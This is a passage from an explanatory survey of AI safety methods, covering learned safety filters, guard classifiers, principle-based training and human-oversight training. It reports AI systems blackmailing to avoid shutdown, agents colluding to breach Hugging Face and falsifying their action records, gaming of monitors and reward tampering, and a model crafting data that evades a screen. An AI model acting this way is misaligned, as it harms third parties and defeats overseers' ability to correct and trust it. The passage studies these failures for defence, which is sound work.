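where f(s, a) is the state that follows action a. V(s) is the lowest value of ℓ that the robot will encounter if it does its best to stay safe from now on. Suppose the robot is 1 metre from the top step and ℓ = d − 0.5, so ℓ is 0.5. If it is moving so fast that even full braking would carry it to 0.2 metres, ℓ will drop to −0.3, and V is already −0.3. The filter lets the policy act while V is positive and otherwise takes the action that leads to the highest V.

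### Failures learned from images

Someone normally has to write ℓ as a formula, which works for distances but not for spilled sweets. Nakamura and colleagues wanted a robot arm to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. They replaced both the formula and the equations of motion with learned components. A world model turns camera images into a vector z, called the latent state, and predicts how z will change after each action. A classifier, trained on images that people have labelled as safe or failed, supplies ℓ(z). The system then solves almost the same equation inside the world model's predictions:

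V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of E[V(z′)] }

where z′ is the predicted next state and E is the average over possible predictions. The robot can therefore work out how to avoid spills without causing any more of them.

The filter needs some examples of spills for training. Its training data consisted of 1,000 runs of random movement, 150 runs in which the arm lifted the bag safely and 150 in which it spilled sweets. Nakamura and colleagues then tested the filter on a policy that had learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. The filter reduced the share of runs with a spill from 73.4% to 26.4%, and three of the four remaining spills each involved a single Skittle.

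They also compared the reachability filter with one based on a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), using the same world model and labels. In this simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. It knocked one over in 36% of attempts with no filter, 20% with the reachability filter and 28% with the CMDP filter. A stricter setting of the CMDP filter reduced this to 22%, but the arm then left 70% of attempts unfinished.

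The filter still worked when the researchers changed the colour of the Skittles bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Spilling was labelled as a failure throughout, so the world model probably mispredicted how the new bags would move.

Gaps in the world model can cause false alarms. In a test with a simulated car, Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model only on runs in which the car went straight or turned left. The filter then classed states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. Hazards missing from the failure labels cause misses instead. If nobody has labelled crushed sweets as a failure, nothing trains the classifier to give them a negative score, however well the world model predicts the crushing. A later filter from the same group also avoids states that the world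 model cannot predict reliably, a general rule that does not depend on a list of hazards.

### Adding a hazard with a photograph

Nakamura and colleagues have to recompute V whenever they add a constraint. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) removes this step. The user supplies an image of the outcome to avoid, and the filter adapts to it while the robot is in use.

The system converts the image into a latent state, z_c, and measures the danger of the present state by its resemblance to z_c:

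ℓ(z; z_c) = −sim(z, z_c)

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. A state counts as a failure if ℓ is at or below a threshold δ. Conformal calibration sets δ from pairs of images that people labelled as similar, so that the failure set includes at least a fraction 1 − α of such pairs. During training, the algorithm picks random images from the recorded data and treats each in turn as the outcome to avoid, so a single filter learns to avoid any of them.

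Ordinary visual similarity is a poor guide to danger, so Agrawal and colleagues first train another network to bring out the relevant features, such as where objects are. In a simulated driving task with 50 constraint images, AnySafe reached 94.2% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe states), compared with 75.5% without the extra network. A filter trained for one fixed obstacle reached 96.5%, so allowing the constraint to vary reduced accuracy only slightly. From 250 starting positions where a collision was avoidable, AnySafe kept the car safe in 92.4% of cases and the fixed filter in 90.8%.

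The researchers replayed 30 movements on a real robot arm that swept chocolates across a table towards a forbidden area. In under 2% of states, AnySafe let the chocolates come closer to the area than the threshold allowed. In another test, the researchers chose a forbidden area between two of the three areas for which they had trained fixed filters. AnySafe detected the danger there, but none of the fixed filters did. Users can also make AnySafe more conservative without retraining it by lowering α. Reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 kept the chocolates further from the forbidden area.

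This shortens the time between discovering a hazard and protecting against it. A nurse who sees the robot catch on a hose could photograph a hose lying across the corridor, and the robot might avoid hoses from then on. However, Agrawal and colleagues assume that the world model saw the constraint image during training, so this would work only if the recorded data already contained hoses. The calibration also needs detailed labels, and its guarantee covers the similarity score but not V, which the filter checks.

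### Where the lists come from

In *Constraint-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Spieker (2021) bases the constraints on a risk and safety analysis of the system. A solver can guarantee its results if the constraint model is correct. Spieker tests the approach on a card game and a grid puzzle. A card game comes with a complete rulebook, so these tests measure how well an agent follows constraints, not how many hazards a risk analysis finds. Yifru and Baheri warn that experts may have a limited view of a changing environment and write constraints that are too strict or overlook risks.

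A set of rules can have gaps even when each rule is sensible. *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* (Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar, 2022) describes a factory where one robot carries items to a buffer that holds a single item, and a second robot takes them away. The first robot may deliver only to an empty buffer, the second may collect only from a full one, and each must deliver an item within five steps of picking it up. Suppose the first robot picks up an item while the buffer is full, because the second is about to empty it. If the second robot then breaks down, the first can no longer deliver in time.

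Raman and colleagues find this gap before training by testing whether an event outside the system's control, such as a breakdown, can turn a permitted sequence of actions into a forbidden one. If it can, no supervisor can enforce the rules as written, and the method computes the largest part of the rules that a supervisor can enforce. In the factory, the first robot must therefore wait until the buffer is empty before it picks anything up. The test found an overlooked combination only because the designers had already included breakdowns among the possible events, and it would not have revealed a hazard they had left out, such as the items leaking acid.

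Listing every hazard is also harder than listing most of them. If a site has 30 hazards and the experts have an independent 95% chance of thinking of each one, the chance that their list is complete is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. With 100 hazards, it is below 1%. The omitted hazards may occur too rarely to cause much harm, but a proof about the listed hazards doesn't show how often the omitted ones occur.

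### Formal guarantees for AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending such proofs to advanced AI. The proposed systems have three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

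Proponents of these methods argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI today to early civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4%.

The proposal depends on a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. Level 3 covers hand-written specifications for limited properties, and they consider some narrow examples achievable soon, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Ensuring that a chatbot never gives harmful advice is much harder, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts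 about the world and people disagree about what harm is. If designers replace harm with something measurable, a system that optimises strongly for that measure may satisfy it while doing real damage.

One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can include the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, that is 99.9% if ε is one in a million but only 37% if it is one in a thousand. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans must predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit.

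These replies are a better defense of the world model than of the specification. The error rate ε covers wrong predictions, but nothing in the formula covers a harm that the specification leaves out. If the specification forbade only falls and collisions, the verifier could still approve a robot with bacteria on its wheels, even if the world model simulated the hospital perfectly, bacteria included.

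A broader specification could cover the bacteria without naming them. If it forbade any action that makes a patient ill, and the world model included the spread of infection, the verifier would reject the robot even though nobody had thought about its wheels. The world model would then have to contain the knowledge of the hazard. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this, and their definition requires the model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification.

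They respond to the difficulty of writing specifications by saying that most other approaches to AI safety need them too, and that AI could help by suggesting specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates disagree. Such a case might reveal a missing hazard if the person reviewing it recognises the harm. The method would then depend on people recognising harms as well as on a written definition.

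The idea is now part of the mainstream research agenda. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes "guaranteed safety by design", which it describes as work on systems guaranteed to meet their specification, either with certainty or with a guaranteed probability. Recent results do not go as far as proving that an AI does no harm. *Containment Verification* (2026) offers guarantees for AI agents that hold even if the model misbehaves, but they cover only properties that designers can state in terms of the agent's actions, the details of those actions and the state of the system. For example, a rule could permit connections only to approved addresses. Such a rule could have stopped ROME's tunnel even if nobody had thought of tunnels, provided that every command passed through the verified interface. It would not stop an agent from doing damage through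 approved connections.

*Containment Verification* reports an experiment in which the verifier accepted the specification and all three of the system's checks passed, yet the actions that mattered for safety went unmonitored. It therefore recommends a further check that each safety property applies to situations the system can actually reach. This would catch a rule that never applies, but not a missing rule. The guarantee does not cover harms that lie in what a model writes rather than in the actions it takes. Those harms need methods that work on the text itself.

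## Written rules and harm categories for language models

No formula can determine whether a paragraph of advice will hurt the person who follows it, so developers who want to prevent harmful text write prohibitions in ordinary language and have a language model apply them. Such a rule can cover many more hazards than a distance limit. For example, "Do not help anyone commit fraud" covers frauds that its author has never heard of, as long as the model recognises them as fraud.

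Developers can generate feedback from a written rule during training, teach a model to reason about the rule, or give it to a separate classifier that checks prompts and answers.

### Principles that generate feedback

Generating feedback from principles goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, wrote 16 short principles about harm. They collected a model's answers to prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour, then asked the model to criticise each answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it. The rewritten answers became training examples. Next, the model compared pairs of answers and picked the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, as others had done with human choices, and used it for reinforcement learning. People still judged which answers were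 helpful, but nobody labelled answers as harmful.

The written principles fit on a few pages. The rest of the hazard knowledge comes from the model, which learned from its pre-training text what people tend to call harmful. The model that applies the principles is therefore also an overseer, and harm it does not recognise goes uncorrected. Correction is also limited by the prompts, because a principle can correct an answer only if some prompt has produced it.

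Anthropic still trains its models on written principles, though the document containing them has grown. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models.

### Teaching a model the policy

In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's models to reason about a written policy before answering. They gave a model a prompt together with the policy for the relevant category, such as self-harm, and had it write out reasoning that referred to the policy. A second model, which also saw the policy, graded the results, and the researchers discarded the poor ones. They then deleted the policy from the prompts and trained on the remaining examples so that the model would recall the rules without being shown them.

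This takes more writing than *Constitutional AI* did, since each category needs a detailed policy and prompts to go with it. The developers hope that a model that knows the rule will apply it to requests in unfamiliar forms. Guan and colleagues reported that the skill carried over to languages and encodings they had left out of the safety training. This novelty is limited because the people who wrote the policy already knew about the hazards, such as bomb-making, even if a request in an unusual code was new to the model.

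Before fine-tuning a model on examples of good behaviour, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained it on synthetic documents that discussed its specification. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on the specification in the documents. Examples alone do not determine what a model should conclude from them. A robot trained on the hospital porters' routes, for instance, could learn to avoid the MRI room or merely to prefer the usual corridor.

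### Training on reasons and training on cases

If explanations determine what a model learns from examples, they may also help it in situations that no example covers. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* on a failure Anthropic had already found in its models. In fictional scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Other scenarios gave them an incentive to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

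Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs across the three kinds of scenario. Nearly all of its safety training consisted of conversations without tools. The researchers concluded that this left a gap when the model acted as an agent, and that it then fell back on expectations from its pre-training text, which includes a lot of science fiction about rogue AIs. Consistent with this explanation, the model misbehaved more often in a sabotage scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

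The researchers then tried several kinds of further training. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with answers that discuss ethics and values | About 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of these | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
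| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The researchers obtained answers that discussed ethics by adding an instruction to the prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents, and removed the instruction before training. The advice data differ more from the tests. In these data, the user is the one who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model only gives advice.

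Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated audit, but the model trained on advice did better. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from its training, however, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. In terms of the formula for misses, it raises r_known and ruins a test that might have revealed a low r_new.

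The advice data worked only after a model rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step the rate was 19%, barely better than with no further training, so the quality of the reasoning seems to matter more than the presence of a dilemma. The data's designers also knew which failure they wanted to fix, and they built the data around norm-breaking and evasion of oversight, the same temptations that the tests contain.

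Anthropic's experiment with fictional stories comes closer to a test of new hazards. The researchers had a model write stories about AIs that act in line with the constitution, and did not aim the stories at blackmail. Training on a large set of these stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This is a substantial effect for text that never mentions the hazard, but the model still blackmails in about one run out of five, which is too often to consider it safe.

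By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, was less hopeful about alignment training in general. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that it "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This broad judgement does not overturn the comparison between reasons and cases. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with older, smaller models and a few scenarios, and they acknowledge that their tests may miss situations in which Claude would do harm. Their experiments are good evidence that explanations generalize further than examples, but a developer still cannot predict which situations an explanation will generalize to.

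### Guards and their categories

A guard classifier, or guard, is a separate model that judges whether a prompt, an answer or both are safe. *YuFeng-XGuard* (Alibaba-AAIG, 2026) describes one with 28 categories of harm, from drug crimes to unlicensed financial advice. Its developers trained it on 2.8 million samples. They drew these from many sources with different standards and removed the samples whose old and new labels disagreed, about 10% of the data. The guard's first token gives its decision, and the probability of that token serves as a confidence score. An operator can set a threshold on the score and ask for an explanation when needed.

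None of the 28 categories describes a model that misleads its own overseers. An operator who worries about this can define a new category in the guard's instructions without retraining the guard. To teach the guard to follow whatever definition it receives, the developers had another language model invent rules for existing samples, such as a new category or a wider version of an old one, and adjusted the correct answers to match.

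A guard with fixed categories needs those categories and many labelled examples before training, and its developers hope it will recognise new instances of each category. A guard that accepts a policy at run time needs only a definition, and its developers hope it can apply unfamiliar definitions too. Someone still has to discover the hazard first, as with the photograph in AnySafe.

Even a listed category may not help if the guard cannot see the evidence. In *EMBGUARD*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) built a guard for robots that examines a camera image and a proposed action. It should object, for example, if a robot is about to water a plant above a power strip. They derived seven risk types from incident reports and safety guidelines, including contamination and infection. The hospital robot's bacteria fall under that type, but they would not show up on camera.

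General knowledge does not fill such gaps automatically. Choi and colleagues also tested a 235-billion-parameter vision-language model that had not received their hazard training. In about half the cases, it correctly judged whether an action was risky, and it identified the specific hazard in only 27% of the risky cases.

### How guards do outside their own lists

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards against rules from eight fields. A language model extracted over 400 risk categories and 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents. Other models then wrote unsafe examples that broke a particular rule, and safe examples on the same topics. The table gives the percentage of unsafe examples that each of five guards caught. GDPR is the European Union's data protection law.

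| Guard | Messaging | GDPR | Finance | Law | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 82 | 88 | 86 | 74 | 55 | 90 |
| WildGuard | 85 | 90 | 77 | 64 | 50 | 86 |
| LlamaGuard 2 | 36 | 60 | 83 | 87 | 36 | 86 |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 55 | 3 | 61 | 66 | 29 | 76 |
| Azure Content Safety | 13 | Under 1 | 0 | Under 1 | Under 1 | 2 |

Azure's guard covers hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and OpenAI's text moderation tool covers a similar list. Both caught none of the unsafe finance examples. Money laundering does not resemble any of the listed harms, so training on them does not teach a guard to flag it. Guards with broader training did far better in finance, but guards that did well in one field did not always do well in another. On code, the best of the 19 guards caught only 56% of the unsafe examples.

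A high catch rate can also be misleading. LlamaGuard 2 flagged 87% of the unsafe legal examples, the highest share of any guard. Its F1 score in that field was only 62%. F1 combines the catch rate, R, with precision, P, the share of flagged examples that really are unsafe:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The unrounded recall of 0.866 and F1 of 0.622 give a precision of about 0.49. The test contained similar numbers of safe and unsafe examples, so LlamaGuard 2 must have flagged most of the safe ones as well.

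Updating a guard may also have uneven effects. Between its second and fourth versions, LlamaGuard's catch rate rose from 36% to 55% on messaging but fell from 60% to 3% on GDPR. Kang and colleagues found that newer guards in a series tend to cover more kinds of risk but can get worse at common ones, so operators have to retest the old categories after an update. Every guard also remained vulnerable to text optimised to get past it.

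Financial regulators and bar associations had already published the rules in this test, so the hazards were new only to guards whose developers had listed different hazards. Hazards that nobody has written down are presumably harder to detect, and a benchmark built from written policies cannot measure how well guards detect them.

### A hazard that was on no list

Emergent misalignment is one such hazard. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the trained model's answers were misaligned, such as recommending dangerous actions or declaring that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave no such answers. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the user in the training prompts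 asked for insecure code for a security class.

Insecure code was a familiar hazard, and guard models have categories for it. The new hazard was that training a model on insecure code affected everything else it did. Before publishing this result, Betley's team asked experts to rate how surprising they would find various possible results, with the real ones mixed in. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the survey showed the result to be highly unexpected. Rating a result is easier than thinking of a hazard unprompted, so the experts would probably not have put this one on a list.

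Developers now screen training data for material that might cause such effects. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested a screen similar to those that Anthropic uses in production. They instructed a Claude model to write data that would pass the screen and still misalign a small research model, and they let it practise against the screen. Given enough attempts, it succeeded. The result shows that data can look harmless to a monitor and still have a harmful effect. It does not show how often harmful data gets through by accident, because the researchers deliberately favoured the attacker and screening is only one of Anthropic's defences. Earlier work that they cite produced broad misalignment from biographical facts that were each innocuous. Checking such facts one at a time against a list of forbidden content would not reveal the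 problem.

Developers can make fast progress on a failure once it has a name and a test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods greatly reduced the failures, and the gains held up on separate tests and on larger models. These methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. All ten failures had public benchmarks, which the agents used to check whether a fix had worked. No such benchmark existed for emergent misalignment before Betley's experiment.

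### How much published risk lists cover

A developer who wants a longer list of harms can borrow from existing lists. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2024) gathers 777 risks from 43 published frameworks and sorts them into 23 subdomains. The average framework mentioned only 34% of the subdomains, and the broadest covered about 70%. Only 12% of the frameworks mentioned pollution of the information ecosystem, but more than 70% dealt with privacy and security, so a developer who combined several frameworks would find many repeated entries.

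These percentages are generous, because a framework that mentions one risk gets credit for the whole subdomain. They also measure each list only against all the lists combined, so they miss any risk that none of the lists contains. The combined list was incomplete, and in 2025 the repository added a subdomain for risks that arise when several AI agents interact.

### The agents of July 2026

A year later, such a risk became real at OpenAI during a difficult cybersecurity test on large numbers of agents. The company intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

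The agents' written instructions told them to solve each task through one specified weakness in the target software and warned that any other approach would fail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents discussed this rule at length and tried hard to get round it. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they hoped to learn from Hugging Face how the test was scored. Agents often recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined in anyway, while others refused. All of them had received the rule, so the failure was not due to a missing instruction.

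Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. METR found disguised actions in about 7% of the records it examined, all of them apparently small trials. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that they expected to read the records, but OpenAI had never set up such a check. The answers the agents already had would have earned full marks.

The overseers had not foreseen that isolated agents would pool their work and take on one another's goals. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the agents' habit of communicating to training that allowed them to cooperate and to tasks that offered no acceptable way to give up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

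Some people at the company had already seen the hazard. In late May, one internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security alert on 27 June led staff to agents using such a board, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. In early July, the agents' activity overloaded a shared service. The security team erased the messages while repairing it, and the evaluations resumed. According to OpenAI, the leaders of that response did not know about the board or why it mattered.

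Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion before the agents' overseers did. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Three days later, an alert about unusual use of credentials led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July OpenAI connected its own agents with the attack.

OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but they were not running on this test. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Its investigators had improved the monitors for these behaviours using hindsight, so this is better evidence about a repeat of the incident than about a hazard nobody has foreseen. In a later OpenAI test, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Safeguards written for ordinary users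 apparently helped with this hazard too, but OpenAI had not applied them to the original evaluation.

OpenAI has since added the behaviours to its training and monitoring. It has also changed what staff do when they are unsure. In June, the staff on call needed a reason to stop the evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

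## Methods that need the overseer to recognise danger on sight

A nurse who would not think to list oxygen hoses as a hazard can still stop a robot that is about to run over one. Some training methods use this ability by having people judge particular situations as they see them and teaching a model to make the same judgements when nobody is watching.

### Blocking actions by hand

Human intervention reinforcement learning, a method from Saunders and colleagues, begins with a person watching a new agent. At each step, the person sees the state s and the agent's proposed action a. If the action would cause a catastrophe, the person sends a safe action a* to the environment instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its usual reward. The system records s, a and whether the person blocked the action.

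After a few hours, the researchers pause training and use these records to train a classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker scores each proposed action from 0 to 1 and blocks any that score above a threshold. The researchers can start with a very low threshold, which causes many false alarms, and raise it until the agent has enough freedom to learn its task. The Blocker then takes over from the person.

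The Blocker has to stay on permanently because the agent forgets what it has learned about catastrophes. Even after one agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3.

Saunders and colleagues tried the method on three Atari games. A person watched for 4.5 hours with the game slowed down, and the Blocker then oversaw 12 to 24 hours of training at normal speed. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

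| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle enters a zone near the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

The Road Runner figure is a fiftyfold improvement, but it still means one death in every 10,000 frames.

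Two of the paper's authors acted as the overseers. The team had defined the catastrophes itself and picked only ones that a person could prevent at the last moment, so the overseers already knew every hazard. The experiment therefore measures how well a classifier can copy people who know exactly what to look for, but not whether those people would notice an unexpected danger.

### How the copy differs from the person

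In Road Runner, the agent could earn more by repeating the first level than by playing the second, so it had an incentive to die at the right moment. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for most of the first 16 million frames. The agent then learned to move along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. That position looks different from the rest of the game, which is probably why the Blocker failed to intervene. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

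Saunders and colleagues rechecked the labels on the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker. They spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes and retrained it, and the average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. They knew something was wrong because the game shows every death, and a failure that the game did not show would not have prompted them to recheck the labels.

A copy can therefore fail because the person made mistakes or because the classifier misjudges a situation unlike its examples. Reinforcement learning makes the classifier's errors more serious, since an agent that is rewarded for a forbidden action may keep trying variations until the classifier fails to block one. This did not happen in Pong, where the forbidden zone is a simple region of the screen. The Pong Blocker even stopped an agent that had previously earned rewards for entering the zone.

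Suppose a nurse would stop the hospital robot in 98% of its 250 yearly encounters with oxygen hoses, and a Blocker reproduces 96% of those stops. The nurse would miss 5 encounters. The Blocker would catch 250 × 0.98 × 0.96, or about 235, and miss about 15. Better training could bring the Blocker's accuracy closer to the nurse's. It might even correct some of the nurse's careless mistakes, because most similar examples would be labelled correctly. But the nurse never stops the robot for bacteria, so every example of contaminated wheels is labelled "safe", and more hours of watching would only add more examples with the same wrong label.

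The person also sees only what the agent does while they are watching. In all three Atari games, catastrophes happen from the start. But if a danger first appeared on a later level, after the person had left, the Blocker would have no examples of it, even if the person would have recognised it at once.

### The cost of watching

To estimate how long a person must watch, Saunders and colleagues use

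C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that was already this careful, collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. The rarer a hazard is, the longer someone must wait to see it. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, they estimate that a person would have to watch for at least a year to see the agent reach every room with a ledge it could fall from.

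Handing over to a Blocker still saves a great deal of labour. In a shorter version of the paper, Saunders and colleagues report that labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took 4 hours. At that rate, a person would need 500 hours to watch all 5 million frames of training. (The paper gives 125 hours, but that is the number of four-hour sessions.)

One suggestion is for the person to take breaks while the agent is somewhere familiar and return when it is about to enter a new area. The system that calls the person back would have to detect every new danger, or block the agent until the person arrives.

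### Judging imagined behaviour

With human intervention, a person can label a dangerous action only after the agent attempts it. ReQueST, the method that Leike and Reddy tested on their navigation task with the trap, lets people label dangerous behaviour that has never happened. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) first train a simulator on recordings from the environment to predict what follows each action. An algorithm uses the simulator to generate sequences of behaviour, and a user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A reward model learns to predict these labels.

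Each label has a fixed reward. A step's reward is the average of these, weighted by the reward model's estimated probability of each label. If good steps are worth 1, neutral steps 0 and unsafe steps −10, a step rated 90% likely to be good and 10% likely to be unsafe gets 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the agent would prefer a neutral step.

The algorithm chooses each imagined sequence, τ, to maximise

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

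Here p(τ) is how likely the sequence is according to the simulator, and λ sets how much realism matters. J measures how useful the sequence would be to label, and takes four forms:

- One favours steps on which several copies of the reward model disagree, since a label there is likely to change their predictions.
- Another favours high predicted reward, which can expose bad behaviour that the reward model wrongly approves of.
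- A third favours low predicted reward. It supplies examples of unsafe behaviour, which would otherwise be scarce.
- The last favours sequences unlike those the user has already labelled.

Once the user is satisfied with the reward model, the agent uses the simulator to predict the results of possible actions, picks those with the highest predicted reward and replans as it acts.

In the navigation task, the reward model learned to classify every unsafe state correctly, and the resulting agent never got caught in the trap. According to Leike and Reddy, the rate at which it reached the goal fluctuated around 60 to 80%, while agents trained in the older way never reached it.

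The right amount of realism varied between tasks. In the navigation task, the agent rarely came near the trap from its starting corner, so ReQueST needed a low λ to invent positions there, though the experiment compared only λ = 0 with strict realism. In a car racing game, ReQueST worked best when every imagined sequence strictly followed the simulator's predictions. Reddy and colleagues note that users can find unusual sequences hard to interpret and label. This makes it harder to find new hazards, because the strangest sequences may be both the most revealing and the hardest to judge.

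The simulator also limits which situations ReQueST can generate. In an experiment on handwritten digits, the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment only 0 to 4. ReQueST could still generate queries about the missing digits because Reddy and colleagues had trained the image generator on all ten.

The users in these tests were programs that applied the true reward function, so the tests did not involve human judgement. This matches the paper's assumption that the user "knows the rewards and unsafe states".

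### ReQueST with real people

Rahtz and colleagues replaced the programs with paid contractors. Their agent had to collect apples in a simulated 3D arena. In one version, it could fall off the edge. In another, its reward depended on the distance between two red blocks, so the agent would tamper with its own training signal if it bumped into one.

Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total steering the agent around the arena, with instructions to explore widely but stay safe. The researchers trained the simulator on recordings of these sessions. Two rounds of feedback on imagined clips then took 10 hours. Contractors drew a curve rating each moment from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), instead of choosing labels. The first round used 500 clips of random behaviour, and the second used 200 clips that the first reward model had rated especially high or low.

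In the arena with the edge, training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than standard reinforcement learning. Even in the best case, the standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. All the falls in ReQueST's training happened because contractors made mistakes while steering. The finished ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent ate all three.

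In the arena with the blocks, the standard agent pushed them as far apart as it could, which kept its reward permanently high, and barely collected any apples. Only ReQueST produced an agent that could do the task, although that agent still touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas.

Rahtz and colleagues also deleted every recording that contained an unsafe event, then repeated the whole process with new feedback on clips from the new simulator. This did not significantly change how safely the agent behaved. The model could therefore learn to avoid falling without having seen a fall, because it had seen the edge and learned that people disliked the agent being close to it. Some dangers have no such warning signs, and Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where safe states differ very little from unsafe ones.

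Falls were new to the model in this test, but the contractors' instructions already told them to draw negative rewards near the edge or a red block. Most people would avoid an edge without instructions, but nothing about the red blocks looks dangerous. A contractor who did not know what the blocks were for would have no reason to object when an agent brushed past one on its way to an apple. The researchers supplied that knowledge, so the result does not show that people can recognise tampering on sight.

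Rahtz and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that people can recognise unsafe states in most current tasks. But they warn that future AI systems may tamper in ways that are harmful because people cannot recognise them, and they call for methods that help people judge such behaviour.

The more recent systems by Feldman, Nakamura, Agrawal and their colleagues have the same limit. Someone must recognise the harm before they can stop the robot, label an image or supply a photograph.

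### Drivers who see the obstacle and still crash

Recognising even a familiar danger is useless if the overseer does not act on it. Partly automated cars are a good test of this, because the driver must watch a machine that nearly always works and take over when it fails.

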